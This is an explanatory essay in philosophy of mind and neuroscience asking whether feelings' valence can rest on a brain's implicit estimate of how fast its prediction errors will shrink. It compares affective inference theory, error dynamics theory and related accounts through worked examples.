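# Can implicit predictive estimates ground conscious feelings?

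## What is an implicit estimate, and what would it be for a feeling to rest on one?

Predictive processing is a family of theories in neuroscience and the philosophy of mind according to which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects itself when the input differs from the prediction. Philosophers and scientists have extended the framework from perception and action to feelings. Affective inference theory, for example, ties how good or bad a feeling is to how fast the brain expects its prediction errors to shrink. Its proponents add that the brain needs no separate record of that expected speed, because the speed follows from other estimates the brain has to make anyway. Such an estimate is implicit, and it is an open question whether it could be enough for a conscious feeling.

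Suppose a pianist has spent a week on a hard piece. In bar 12 her left hand has to play three notes in the time her right hand plays four, and she still breaks down there about as often as on the first day. On the eighth day she tries the bar and breaks down again, but feels encouraged. A friend who hears no improvement asks her what she expects, and she cannot say.

### Feeling and valence

Her encouragement is a feeling, or affective experience, which is a conscious state that is pleasant or unpleasant. Relief, fear and the sense of being stuck are feelings too. Valence is the felt positivity or negativity of such a state. It varies in strength, so mild encouragement and elation differ in valence though both are positive. Joffily and Coricelli (2013), in *Emotional Valence and the Free Energy Principle*, note that emotion researchers also apply the word to the events that set off an emotion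 and to the faces, gestures and words that express it. Some states may also steer behaviour towards some things and away from others, as feelings do, without being felt. This is usually called "unconscious valence"; here, "valence" alone means the felt kind.

A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. In 1995 the philosopher Ned Block distinguished this from access consciousness, which Fernández Velasco and Loev (2024), in *Metacognitive Feelings*, describe as covering the aspects of experience that people can report to themselves and others. They hold that some feelings are phenomenally conscious but not directly accessible, and that these form a background that colours experience but cannot be reported. This view is contested, but the pianist's case does not depend on it, because she readily reports her encouragement. She cannot report any estimate behind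 it, but a feeling can be fully accessible even if whatever produces it is not.

Her encouragement is also a metacognitive feeling, a kind of feeling that psychologists have studied for decades. Metacognitive feelings concern a person's own mental capacities and processes, as when a quiz contestant senses that she knows an answer and hits the buzzer before it comes to her. Fernández Velasco and Loev contrast these feelings with metacognitive judgments, which people reach by deliberate inference. The pianist could make such a judgment by counting her clean attempts at bar 12 and working out a trend, but she hasn't done this.

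### Prediction, error and precision

In *The self-evidencing brain*, Hohwy explains predictive processing by starting with elementary statistics. A statistician has some readings produced by a hidden cause and fits a model to them. The simplest model is the mean. If the readings are 8, 10 and 12, the mean is 10, and the squared distances from it add up to 8. The smaller that total, the better the model's chance of predicting the next reading. According to the theory, the brain is in the statistician's position. The hidden causes are things in the world and in the body, the readings are sensory signals, and the model is whatever in the brain predicts those signals. The prediction error is the mismatch between the predicted and actual input.

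Suppose the next reading is 13, an error of 3. How much that error matters depends on how noisy the readings are. If they scatter widely, an error of 3 is no reason to change the model, because a model that changed to fit every reading would be fitting noise. If the instrument is accurate, the same error means that the model is wrong. So the system also needs to estimate how much the signal varies. Precision is the inverse of variance, so a signal with a variance of 4 has a precision of 0.25. The brain has to estimate these values, as it does everything else about the causes of its input.

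Errors then change estimates. In the simple formulation in *Predictive coding and neurocomputational psychiatry*, the change in an estimate equals a learning rate multiplied by the prediction error:

Δμ = η × ε

Here μ is the estimate, ε is the prediction error and η is the learning rate, the share of the error by which the system revises the estimate. Precision affects the revision through η. In the textbook case of one prediction and one signal, both with normally distributed noise, the best learning rate is the signal's precision divided by the sum of the two precisions. If the signal has a precision of 3 and the prediction a precision of 1, the learning rate is three quarters, and an error of 4 moves the estimate by 3. If the precisions are swapped, the same error moves it by 1.

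The system can reduce error by revising its estimate or, as Hohwy explains, by changing its input. The theory uses the second way to explain action. The pianist's motor system predicts the sensations of a finger landing on a key, and the finger moves to make the prediction true. Attention means relying on the errors that the system expects to be precise. All of this happens on several levels at once. Lower levels deal with fast regularities, such as the onset of a single note, and higher levels with slower ones, such as the shape of a phrase. Each level passes upwards only the part of its input that it failed to predict.

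The philosopher Andy Clark introduced the name "predictive processing" in 2013. According to *The phantastic organ*, it soon became a synonym for the minimisation of precision-weighted prediction errors. Hohwy assumes the most ambitious form of the framework, on which minimising prediction error is the only thing the brain does. Sprevak (2024), in *Predictive coding I*, finds the exact content of the view unclear and warns against confusing it with weaker and more widely accepted ideas, such as that the brain learns a model of the world. Brucklacher, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive processing in neuroscience, computational modeling and psychology*, see great potential in the framework but write that major steps remain before anyone can say precisely how the brain implements it. To ask whether feelings can rest on implicit estimates, we need to assume only that the brain computes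 prediction errors and estimates their precision, not that it does nothing else, as Hohwy assumes.

### The learning rate and the speed at which errors shrink

Writers discussing valence in this framework often switch between different rates without distinguishing them. The learning rate is a setting of the system, while the speed at which errors shrink depends on both that setting and the world. For example, suppose a system tracks a quantity with a learning rate of one half, and its estimate starts 10 units off. After each correction, the quantity either stays where it is or moves further from the estimate.

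| What the quantity does | Error on trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 | Trial 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays put | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Moves away by 5 each time | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Moves away by 8 each time | 10 | 13 | 14.5 | 15.25 |

The learning rate is the same in every row, yet the error falls in the first, stays constant in the second and rises in the third. Even within the first row, the fall slows from 5 to 2.5 to 1.25 while the learning rate stays at one half. The learning rate does affect how the error changes. If the quantity is constant and the signal is clean, a learning rate closer to one makes the error disappear sooner. But the same increase can make the error larger when the signal is noisy, because the estimate starts to follow the noise.

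The actual rate is how fast prediction error is falling, with a minus sign if it is rising. The expected rate is how fast the system predicts its error will fall or rise. The two rates can differ. For example, a system in the third row might predict that its error is about to fall.

We can't determine the pianist's actual rate from her friend's count of mistakes. It may not be zero even though she plays no better, because the rate depends on prediction errors rather than wrong notes. If her brain predicts the breakdown in bar 12 and the breakdown comes, the wrong notes produce little prediction error, and her first clean run through the bar might produce a lot. Her prediction errors may also be decreasing at one level (where her fingers will land, say) and not at another.

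### Persons and their parts

When we say that a brain "predicts" or "estimates", we use words that apply first of all to people. Daniel Dennett gave philosophers terms for this in *Content and Consciousness* (1969), where he distinguished personal from sub-personal levels of explanation. His example was pain. *Personal and sub-personal* (Hornsby, 2000) quotes his view that once we have said that a person is in pain, that she knows where it hurts and that this made her react, we have said all there is to say in personal terms. For a different kind of explanation, we have to turn to the brain and nervous system.

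Drayson explains the purpose of the distinction in *The personal/subpersonal distinction*. Psychologists in the 1960s were breaking down a person's capacities, such as seeing depth, into simpler ones and assigning those to subsystems. Critics objected that only whole persons discriminate or calculate, and that a little calculator inside the head would need another inside it. Dennett replied that the parts behave enough like persons to justify the words, and that the regress stops because each layer of parts is simpler than the last, until psychological terms are no longer needed. On this view, we can legitimately say that part of the pianist's brain predicts, meaning that it computes a value and compares it with an input, and the pianist herself need not be predicting anything.

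"Sub-personal state" has since become ambiguous, as Drayson shows. Some writers use it for any state in a theory of subsystems, including states that correspond to ordinary beliefs. Others reserve it for states with no such counterpart, which the philosopher Stephen Stich called subdoxastic. Examples are the stored rules of grammar that let a child learn to speak and the early stages of vision that turn light intensities into edges. People cannot reason with the contents of such states or put them into words. In this narrower sense, which is the useful one here, a sub-personal estimate belongs to a part or process of the brain and not to the person, who neither holds it as a belief nor can report it.

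This poses a difficulty for any attempt to base feelings on such estimates. Dennett added in 1969 that when we abandon the personal level we also abandon, in a very real sense, the subject matter of pains. Hornsby defends that early position, on which it makes no sense to identify a person's mental states with states of her brain. Elton (2000), in *Consciousness*, likewise claims that consciousness is found only at the personal level of explanation. Drayson, however, points out that Dennett's distinction is between kinds of explanation and does not specify how the two kinds relate. Calling the expected rate sub-personal therefore does not refute the idea that feelings rest on it, but defenders of that idea still have to explain how the two are connected.

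### Explicit and implicit

A system represents a quantity explicitly if it has a distinct state or variable that stands for the quantity and that other processes can read. It has an implicit estimate if no distinct state stands for the quantity but a value for it follows from what the system represents or does. For example, a shop's ledger may list each day's takings and costs but have no column for profit. A reader can't look up the profit but can calculate it from the entries.

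A value can also be implicit in a system's behavior alone. Suppose a device stores no precisions but always revises its estimate by three quarters of the error. By the formula above, it treats its input as three times as precise as its predictions.

Information can be explicit without being conscious. Dennett observes that some levels of the visual system must have access to information about the inner ear and about rapid eye movements, to which people themselves have no access. One part of the brain can thus use information from another without the person being aware of it. Conversely, an implicit belief can belong to the person rather than to a subsystem. The pianist believes that her piece has fewer than a million notes, although the thought has never crossed her mind. According to affective inference theory, the expected rate would be both implicit and sub-personal.

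These are working definitions, and philosophers have stricter accounts of what makes a representation explicit. "Follows from" is broad enough to include facts that have no effect on behavior. The number of days on which the takings ended in a seven also follows from the ledger, but no one in the shop behaves any differently because of it.

### What "ground" could mean

A feeling might be related to an estimate in any of three ways. The weakest is correlation. Perhaps the pianist's encouragement and her brain's expected rate rise together because she slept well, and neither affects the other. A stronger possibility is that the expected rate causes the encouragement by setting off a further process, which is the feeling. Something else, such as a drug, could then set off the same process, and so produce the same feeling, without changing the estimate. The strongest possibility is that the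 pleasantness of her encouragement consists in the expected rate. In the same way, a piece's fast tempo consists in its beats coming close together and is not a further effect of their closeness.

Published formulations vary in strength. Fernández Velasco and Loev write that the expected rate "corresponds to" the valence of a metacognitive feeling, which fits all three readings. In *The feeling of grip*, Kiverstein and colleagues (2019) describe a literature in which valenced experiences are "identical with" changes in the rate, and identity is the strongest reading. Joffily and Coricelli define valence mathematically as the negative of the rate at which free energy changes over time. Free energy is, roughly, a measure of total prediction error. Their definition settles how the word "valence" is used in the model, but not whether anyone feels the quantity it refers to.

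Philosophers say that one fact grounds another when the second holds because of the first, which requires more than correlation. A causal link would explain why the pianist came to feel encouraged on the eighth day and not on the seventh, but not what the pleasantness of her encouragement is. Affective inference theory makes its most ambitious claim about what that pleasantness is.

### The disputed thesis

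The strong form of the disputed thesis is that the valence of a feeling consists in the rate at which the system expects its prediction errors to shrink or grow. On this view, the system need not represent that rate explicitly, because an estimate of it is already implicit in the system's estimates of precision.

It takes four steps to get there:

1. Valence follows a rate of change in prediction error, and not simply the amount of error.
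2. The rate in question is the expected rate, not the actual one.
3. A system that estimates precision thereby has an estimate of the expected rate.
4. An estimate that is only implicit can be conscious, so that a person feels it as pleasant or unpleasant.

Someone can accept some of these steps and reject others. Someone who accepts the first two and rejects the third will conclude that the brain needs a separate variable for the expected rate, and will have to look for one. Someone who rejects only the fourth can grant that an implicit estimate makes the pianist try bar 12 again, but deny that it has anything to do with how the attempt feels.

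## How could a feeling correspond to the speed at which prediction errors shrink?

The idea that feelings depend on the speed of progress is older than predictive processing. In 1990 the psychologists Charles Carver and Michael Scheier proposed that people control their actions through two feedback loops. The first compares a person's situation with her goal, and her actions reduce the difference. The second measures how quickly the difference is shrinking and compares that speed with a reference rate. This second loop produces good feelings when progress is faster than the reference rate and bad feelings when it is slower.

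Suppose a man has to clear snow from 20 metres of path, and his reference rate is one metre a minute. He feels good at two metres a minute, bad at half a metre a minute, and neither at one metre a minute, however much snow is left. In *Affective Value in the Predictive Mind*, Van de Cruys (2017) repeats Carver and Scheier's conclusion that someone whose reference rate is too high will feel bad more often than good, even if she is progressing very fast.

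A reference rate is a standard and need not be a prediction. The man may aim for a metre a minute while predicting that he will manage half that. Van de Cruys applies the idea to predictive processing and treats the reference rate as an expected rate. This is natural in a framework where goals are a kind of prediction, but it blurs the difference between the speed a system aims for and the speed it predicts.

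### Why the amount of error is not enough

The simplest way to tie feelings to prediction errors would be to treat every error as unpleasant. Van de Cruys and Wagemans (2011) came close to this view in *Putting reward in art*, which tried to explain why people enjoy paintings that are hard to make sense of. They argued that any error feels bad at first, even when the outcome is better than predicted. On their evolutionary explanation, overlooking a threat usually harms an animal more than reacting to a false alarm, so a negative first reaction is safer. A reappraisal can follow immediately and make the experience positive.

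Even in 2011, though, Van de Cruys and Wagemans tied pleasure to a change. They argued that viewers enjoy recovering a pattern from a picture that at first seemed disordered. Predictability alone doesn't give this pleasure, since a tune stuck in someone's head is extremely predictable, yet people rarely call it beautiful. *Uncertainty as a Gateway to Beauty* likewise attributes the pleasure of art to turning uncertainty into meaning, not to the uncertainty itself. So when Van de Cruys later based valence on the rate at which error falls, he was extending an idea from the earlier account.

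The amount of prediction error can't explain valence by itself, because there is always some error. If valence were simply the negative of the error, an error of 2 would feel better than an error of 10 but would still feel bad, and only perfect prediction would feel neutral. We could add a threshold so that errors below 5, say, feel good. But then an error of 4 would feel equally good whether it had just fallen from 15 or risen from 1. Someone who has nearly solved a puzzle would feel the same as someone who is starting to get confused. If the threshold moved with recent errors, 4 could count as low after 15 and high after 1, but valence would then already depend on how the error changes.

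Van de Cruys gives the example of a meal, which is more rewarding to a hungrier person because her error (the mismatch between the actual and the expected state of her body) starts higher and so has further to fall. He also cites an experiment by Schouppe and colleagues using the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word that may spell out a different colour. Mismatched words were unpleasant, but correctly naming their ink colour produced more positive affect than doing so for matching words. Both kinds of trial end with a correct answer, so the end state can't explain the difference, but a fall in error from a higher starting point could. Van de Cruys calls this evidence only suggestive, because experimenters can rarely be sure what their participants are predicting.

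Van de Cruys concludes that, in tracking how fast prediction errors shrink, the brain compares errors only within one domain, such as one kind of input or one activity. If a system compared errors across unrelated tasks, it could reduce its error quickly by switching from a hard task to a trivial one. He quotes the roboticists Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, who imagine a robot that stops trying to predict the movements of a leaf in the wind and stares at a white wall. The robot's error drops sharply even though it has learned nothing.

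He writes that valence is nothing over and above the changes in error, but also that falling errors seem to cause positive affect. His arguments support a link between valence and these changes, but do not establish whether the changes are valence or cause it.

### Valence as a derivative

Error dynamics theory is the view that valence is the actual rate at which prediction error falls or rises. Joffily and Coricelli gave it a mathematical form in *Emotional Valence and the Free Energy Principle*. Their basic quantity is free energy, F, which is the sum of two terms:

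F = divergence + surprise

Surprise is high when the system's model makes the sensory data improbable. Divergence measures how far the system's current estimate of what caused the data is from the best estimate its model allows. Divergence is never negative, so F is never lower than surprise. If the noise is normally distributed, reducing F amounts to reducing prediction error. In other cases, what is true of F may not be true of prediction error.

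In symbols, their definition makes valence −F′(t), where F′ is the speed at which F is changing at time t, so valence is positive when free energy falls. If F is constant, valence is neutral, whether F is high or low. The second derivative, F″, is the rate at which the speed itself changes. Joffily and Coricelli use the two derivatives to define seven states:

| What free energy is doing | F′ | F″ | State |
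|---|---|---|---|
| Falling faster and faster | Negative | Negative | Hope |
| Falling more and more slowly | Negative | Positive | Happiness |
| Rising faster and faster | Positive | Positive | Fear |
| Rising more and more slowly | Positive | Negative | Unhappiness |
| Starting to fall after a rise | Just below zero | Negative | Relief |
| Starting to rise after a fall | Just above zero | Positive | Disappointment |
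| Staying constant | Zero | Zero | Neutral surprise |

It follows that an agent can get from a negative emotion to a positive one only through relief, and back only through disappointment.

Earlier theories separated hope from happiness by degree of certainty. A woman waiting for a train hopes it will be on time while she is unsure, and is happy once she is sure it will be. Joffily and Coricelli define these feelings only by how free energy is changing now, without reference to certainty or forecasts. This makes it hard to see how someone could begin to hope before anything has improved, unless their free energy has already begun to fall at some other level.

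Joffily and Coricelli define valence separately for each level of the brain's hierarchy, which lets them explain pleasant surprises. If an old friend who lives far away appears at the door, his arrival violates predictions about where he is, which is unpleasant at the levels that deal with the physical causes of sensations. But it also fulfils a more abstract expectation of being close to people one loves, which is pleasant at a higher level. One objection is that, with enough levels, it is nearly always possible to find one where free energy fell. Joffily and Coricelli reply that any test has to assume a particular model of how the agent's sensations arise. They suspect that felt valence depends mainly on the higher levels, but leave the question to experiment. Until it is answered, the definition gives a person many valences at once and no rule for working out from them how she feels.

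### A simulation with a slot machine

Joffily and Coricelli also propose that the function of valence is to regulate the learning rate. When free energy rises, the world has probably changed, so recent input should get more weight than old input. They tested this on two simulated agents that had to learn how often a slot machine paid one dollar rather than nothing.

There were 320 plays. For the first 100, the machine paid with a probability of 0.5. For the next 120, the probability switched between 0.9 and 0.1 every 20 plays. The last 100 plays repeated the first 100 outcomes in the same order.

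One agent estimated volatility explicitly. It tracked how strongly the machine tended to pay and also how changeable that tendency was. The other agent's model assumed that the tendency never changed, and had no estimate of volatility. Instead, this agent used the latest change in free energy to adjust its uncertainty about the tendency:

new variance = old variance × exp(λ × ΔF − τ)

Here ΔF is the rise in free energy over the last play, which is valence with the sign reversed. The parameter λ is the agent's sensitivity to valence, and τ is a constant that Joffily and Coricelli interpret as mood. More uncertainty means a higher learning rate. With λ at 0.8 and τ at −0.13, a one-unit rise in free energy multiplies the variance by about 2.5, while a one-unit fall roughly halves it.

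With λ and τ both at zero, the second agent learned less and less from each play, and its estimate settled at one half, which was correct during the calm stages but wrong for every play between them. With a slightly negative mood (τ = −0.13) and λ still at zero, it followed the changing odds much as the volatility agent did. When Joffily and Coricelli raised λ to 0.8, it reacted faster and its estimates came closer to the true probabilities. Its uncertainty rose after negative valence, fell after positive valence and returned to a fairly stable baseline once the odds stopped changing. The volatility agent's estimates, by contrast, were less stable in the last 100 plays than in the first 100, although the outcomes in both sets were identical.

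The valence agent needed two hidden states and two parameters, while the volatility agent needed three hidden states (the outcome, the tendency and the volatility) and three parameters. The valence agent's simplicity could be a reason to prefer it, but valence contributed less than this comparison suggests. A constant mood was enough to make the agent follow the changing odds, and sensitivity to valence only made it quicker. The comparison shows that a signal of changing free energy can replace a volatility estimate in this task, but it used one sequence of outcomes and one set of parameters for the volatility agent.

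Joffily and Coricelli also ran the task 100 times with new outcomes and an intermediate sensitivity of 0.4, measuring the agent's uncertainty immediately after each emotion began. The mean variance was 0.68 after hope or fear and 0.58 after happiness or unhappiness in the calm stages, and 1.07 and 0.69 in the changeable stage. This agrees with the older theories, which associate hope and fear with uncertainty, even though the new definitions don't include uncertainty. The result gives the labels some support, but it comes from a program, and people's hopes and fears may not follow the same pattern.

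Joffily and Coricelli say their agent does not estimate valence, meaning that valence is not among the hidden causes the agent infers, each with its own uncertainty. They allow that humans might represent valence that way. But the program computes ΔF as a number and uses it in a further calculation. The simulated agent therefore represents its actual rate explicitly, so the simulation is not an example of a purely implicit rate.

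### The actual rate, the expected rate and the difference

Writers who connect feelings with progress may mean the actual rate of progress, the expected rate, or the difference between them. Error dynamics theory uses the actual rate, and affective inference theory uses the expected rate. Carver and Scheier use the difference, if we read their reference rate as an expected one.

Van de Cruys uses both the actual rate and its difference from the expected rate to explain feelings. He points out that a person walking down a street constantly reduces sensory errors but usually feels little, which suggests that reductions matter only when they are faster or slower than expected. Peek-a-boo fits this account. When the face disappears, the baby's prediction error rises sharply, and the baby expects it to fall slowly. When the face returns, the error vanishes much faster than expected, and the baby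 laughs. But Van de Cruys also thinks that steady progress in reducing errors can produce a diffuse sense of well-being, which he attributes to the actual rate.

The philosopher Joëlle Proust made a related proposal in 2015. She holds that the difference between the observed and expected rates of change determines how intensely we feel a valence. On her view, when things go as expected and little is at stake, a feeling has valence but no affect. (Her "affect" is narrower than "affective experience" as used here.) For example, people aren't thrilled to get over a minor obstacle they knew they would get over. When the rate of change is faster or slower than expected, the valence becomes vivid, as when a tennis player who rarely serves aces serves one.

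The three quantities can differ in sign. Suppose a system's error over seven trials is 20, 14, 12, 15, 16, 13 and 8, and the system always expects the next change to equal the last. After the error falls from 20 to 14, the system expects it to fall by another 6, but it falls by only 2. In the table, a positive rate means falling error, and the last column applies Joffily and Coricelli's definitions to the same numbers.

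| Trials | Error | Actual rate | Expected rate | Actual minus expected | State on their definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 | 14 to 12 | +2 | +6 | −4 | Happiness |
| 3 to 4 | 12 to 15 | −3 | +2 | −5 | Disappointment |
| 4 to 5 | 15 to 16 | −1 | −3 | +2 | Unhappiness |
| 5 to 6 | 16 to 13 | +3 | −1 | +4 | Relief |
| 6 to 7 | 13 to 8 | +5 | +3 | +2 | Hope |

All three quantities are positive only between trials 6 and 7. Between trials 3 and 4, the error rises although the system expected it to fall, so only the expected rate is positive. The same may be true of the pianist on the eighth day. If her error at bar 12 has risen but her brain expected it to fall, her encouragement fits only the expected rate.

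Because this system expects every change to repeat, its shortfall or surplus equals the change in its actual rate, which F″ measures with the sign reversed. Joffily and Coricelli's second derivative can therefore substitute for a comparison with an expectation, but only in a system with expectations this crude. A system that had learned that progress usually slows down might not be disappointed by a fall of 6 followed by a fall of 2.

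The theories also have different implications when only the expectation changes. Suppose a student's error is falling at a rate of 4, and her expected rate rises from 2 to 6. Her actual rate minus her expected rate drops from +2 to −2, so on Carver and Scheier's account she should feel worse. Affective inference theory implies that she should feel better, and error dynamics theory implies that she should feel the same.

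Steady pain is hard for error dynamics theory to explain. If an injury produces a constant error, the actual rate of error reduction is zero and the pain should feel neutral, but it hurts. Van de Cruys maintains that tissue damage always violates a prediction of bodily integrity. This explains why the error persists but not why a persistent error is unpleasant. The difference between the actual and expected rates explains the unpleasantness better, provided that the body keeps expecting the error to fall. But if the expected rate alone determined the feeling, that expectation would make the pain pleasant, which is absurd. Fernández Velasco and Loev can reply that their claim is about metacognitive feelings, and bodily pain is not one of these. Their further reason for rejecting the actual rate is that they think errors cannot be conscious.

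### Why it would be useful to track the rate

In *The feeling of grip*, Kiverstein and colleagues argue that being sensitive to how fast prediction errors change would help any creature that has to keep its errors low. If two agents both eliminate an error, the one that does it faster will do better in the long run. An agent that registers this rate can also adjust its precision estimates as it acts. It should trust its current course of action less and the errors more when errors are rising quickly, and it can be confident in what it is doing when they are falling steadily.

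Such an agent also knows when to stop an activity. Kiverstein and colleagues describe someone who joins a large swimming class where the others can already swim well. Every exercise is too hard, the teacher has no time for her, and she feels like leaving. They think the feeling is useful because she would learn more in a beginners' class. Someone insensitive to it might stay and keep failing.

Sensitivity to how fast errors shrink would also explain why creatures that try to reduce error seek out new things. Familiar situations leave little error to reduce, and in situations that are far too complex, the error doesn't fall. Agents that seek fast reductions will therefore end up in situations slightly beyond their present skill. Roboticists have built machines on this principle that progress from simpler to more complex skills without a set curriculum.

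Unlike Van de Cruys, Kiverstein and colleagues ascribe valence to the possibilities for action in a person's surroundings, such as an apple that looks inviting when she is hungry, and not to her emotional experience. They also introduce the rate as the speed at which error falls, but then describe a steep fall as one that is faster than the agent expected. These are different, because a fall can be steep and fully expected. Their example of a person on crutches, who is frustrated because she moves much more slowly than before, concerns the difference between the actual and the expected rate.

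Whether the swimmer should stay depends on how fast her errors will fall if she does. Her progress so far is evidence about this, and if it differs from what she expected, she has reason to revise her forecast. But staying could be worthwhile even if she has made no progress, because the teacher might be about to help her.

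## Why would feelings follow the expected speed and not the actual one?

A forecast of her progress would help the swimmer decide whether to stay in her class, but it doesn't follow that her feelings depend on one. Her brain could use the forecast without her feeling anything, and her feelings could depend on the progress she has actually made. Fernández Velasco and Loev's main argument for the expected rate, which they first published in 2020, is about what can be conscious:

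1. Only predictions make up the content of conscious experience.
2. Valence is part of the content of conscious experience.
3. The actual rate at which prediction error falls is not a prediction.
4. Therefore, valence is not the actual rate.

Fernández Velasco and Loev argue against Van de Cruys, who thinks that people experience changes in error as valence. On the usual view in predictive processing, the brain uses errors to correct its predictions, and people experience only the predictions. Fernández Velasco and Loev infer that if errors can't be conscious, changes in error can't be either.

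The brain can predict how its own errors will develop, just as it predicts sights and sounds. In affective inference theory, valence corresponds to this prediction, the rate at which those errors are expected to change.

### What the expected rate explains

The sign of the expected rate determines whether a feeling is pleasant or unpleasant, and the size determines how strong that valence is. An expected rate of +4 feels better than +1, −4 feels worse than −1, and a rate near zero hardly feels good or bad.

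Feelings are also usually about something. When a hiker meets a bear, her brain infers that the bear is likely to change the brain's expected rate, and that the bear's danger is the reason. Fernández Velasco and Loev think the brain binds the bear and its danger to the valence, much as it binds a ball's colour to its shape, so that she experiences fear of a dangerous bear.

Fernández Velasco and Loev explain moods as cases in which the brain can't find a particular cause. The cause may be a chemical fluctuation the brain can't observe, or there may be no single cause, as when someone does slightly badly at many things over a week. Her expected rate falls, but she has nothing in particular to feel bad about. The world as a whole then seems to offer few opportunities, which they think is what depression is like.

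Their main example is music. When a listener has got used to a pattern and the music changes, her brain expects its prediction errors to rise, which is unpleasant. As she becomes more confident of predicting the new pattern, her brain expects those errors to fall, and she enjoys the music again. She can also have expectations on several timescales. If she senses that she is about to grasp how the whole piece works, she may enjoy it even while the next few notes still confuse her.

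This explanation works only if the listener is pessimistic at first. Once the pattern has changed, her error has already jumped. If her brain expects to learn the new pattern, it should expect the error to fall, and she should feel pleasure immediately. If it expects the error to stay high, the expected rate of change is zero, and she should feel neither good nor bad. The change is unpleasant only if her brain expects the error to rise further, which it may do with difficult modern music but is less likely to do with a key change in a pop song.

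### Why think that only predictions are conscious?

Fernández Velasco and Loev take this claim from Hohwy, who defends it as the best explanation of a range of facts about perception, including illusions and the binding of features into objects. His best-known example is binocular rivalry. An experimenter shows a face to one of a person's eyes and a house to the other. The person sees the face for a while, then the house, then the face again, although neither picture changes.

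On Hohwy's explanation, the brain compares hypotheses about what is in front of it. It weighs how probable each hypothesis was beforehand (its prior) against how well it fits the input from both eyes (its likelihood). With some made-up numbers, the comparison might look like this:

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A face | 0.499 | 0.1 | 0.0499 | 49.1% |
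| A house | 0.499 | 0.1 | 0.0499 | 49.1% |
| A face and a house in one place | 0.002 | 0.9 | 0.0018 | 1.8% |

The blend fits the input best but is less probable overall, because faces and houses almost never occupy the same place. The other two hypotheses are equally probable, so a small disturbance can put either of them ahead. If the face hypothesis leads, its predictions account for the signals from one eye, while the signals from the other eye keep producing error. This error eventually puts the house hypothesis ahead, and the process repeats in reverse. At each moment, the person sees whatever the leading hypothesis predicts.

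Hohwy extends the view to bodily sensations, since people who expect a harmless stimulus to hurt tend to feel pain. Seth and Friston (2016), in *Active interoceptive inference and the emotional brain*, apply the view to emotion and call predictions, rather than errors, the "preferred vehicle" of conscious emotional experience. The review *Emotion Beyond Bias* (2026) also treats emotions as states that the brain infers, and it rejects the looser claim that they are prediction errors.

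Rivalry is good evidence that visual experience follows the winning hypothesis. While the person sees the face, the house produces a large error that she doesn't see. But errors might still contribute to other kinds of experience. The experiment doesn't rule out, for example, that the growing error makes her uneasy. Hohwy's account is also limited to access consciousness and leaves phenomenal experience aside, according to the review *Bayesian theories of consciousness*. Valence is phenomenal, so Fernández Velasco and Loev need the account to cover more than it was meant to explain.

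Even if all conscious contents are predictions, not all predictions are conscious. On Hohwy's account, a hypothesis has to be precise as well as accurate to become conscious, which in this framework means that the person has to attend to what it is about. *Awareness as inference in a higher-order state space* (2020) separates awareness from perceptual content and adds a state that represents whether the brain is aware of anything. So the actual rate may be ruled out because it isn't a prediction, but being a prediction isn't enough to make the expected rate conscious.

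It is also unclear whether "only predictions are conscious" is a finding or a definition. Theorists call whatever the brain settles on as the best account of its input a prediction, and whatever is left over an error. If someone reported a feeling that seemed to follow the error, theorists could always reply that her brain must have predicted it. No counterexample could then refute the claim, but the claim would give us no reason to reject the view that feelings follow the actual rate. To establish it as a finding, researchers would have to measure predictions and errors separately and show that feelings follow only the predictions.

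Researchers are still testing related claims about vision. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, a study protocol from December 2025, describes two experiments, neither of which is about feelings. One tests whether stimuli that have faded from the edge of a person's view reappear sooner when the person samples the scene actively than when they view it passively.

### Two meanings of "content"

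The "content" of a mental state usually means what the state represents, but people also use the word for whatever does the representing, which philosophers call the vehicle. In a newspaper report of a flood, the flood is the content and the ink is the vehicle. When someone sees a face during binocular rivalry, the face is the content and a prediction is the vehicle.

If "content" means what a state represents, the claim that only predictions make up conscious content is false, because the person in the experiment sees a face and not a prediction. If it means the vehicle, the state that does the representing, the claim may be true, but it doesn't rule out feelings that represent the actual rate. People see faces because their brains predict them, and a person could likewise feel pleasure because their brain predicts how fast its errors are currently falling. Fernández Velasco and Loev come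 close to accepting this when they write, in explaining error dynamics theory, that valence represents the actual rate.

In predictive processing, a "prediction" can be about the present, such as the hypothesis that there is a face in front of me. Suppose a brain's error fell from 10 to 8 over the last second, so the actual rate is 2 per second. The brain monitors its error imperfectly and estimates the current rate at 1.5. It has also learned that progress tends to slow down, so it forecasts a rate of 0.5 for the next second. If only predictions can be conscious, then valence can't be the actual rate, but it could be either the estimate of the current rate or the forecast. Fernández Velasco and Loev choose the forecast, but their argument gives no reason to prefer it to the estimate.

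The same point helps those who tie valence to the difference between the expected and actual rates. In *Mastering uncertainty*, a 2022 account of why people enjoy video games, players feel good when their errors fall faster than expected. A brain could represent this difference, even though it isn't a prediction.

A defender of the forecast could reply that an estimate of the current rate and a forecast hardly differ over a fraction of a second. But they can differ a lot over a week of piano practice, so we need cases to decide between them. Fear is one case that favours the forecast. Suppose a ranger tracking a tagged bear finds it exactly where she expected. The sight produces little error, and her errors aren't rising, but she is afraid of what the bear may do next.

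Relief is evidence that feelings follow the current rate rather than the expected one. When someone finds the keys she has been looking for, her error drops at once. She has no reason to expect it to drop further, so her expected rate should be about zero, yet she feels relieved. Fernández Velasco and Loev could say that finding the keys improves her expectations about the rest of her morning. This might be true if she was late for a train, but people are also relieved to find their keys when they have nowhere to go.

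### Solms and Friston on felt uncertainty

In *How and Why Consciousness Arises* (2018), the neuropsychologist Mark Solms and the neuroscientist Karl Friston argue that perception is unconscious in itself and becomes conscious only when feeling is extended to it. They reject the idea that consciousness consists in the winning perceptual hypotheses, and they call affect "felt uncertainty".

On their account, a system can reduce its free energy by acting, by changing what it perceives, or by adjusting its precision estimates. They identify consciousness with the last of these. Solms (2019), in *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle*, gives the equation for it, in which ω is precision and e is prediction error:

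change in ω = ½ × (1/ω − e²)

Suppose precision is 1. An error of 2 changes it by ½ × (1 − 4), or −1.5. The system becomes less certain, which according to Solms is unpleasant. An error of 0.5 changes precision by ½ × (1 − 0.25), or about +0.38, which is pleasant. The inverse of precision, 1/ω, is the squared error the system expects on average. The equation therefore makes a feeling unpleasant when errors are larger than expected and pleasant when they are smaller, whether or not the errors are falling.

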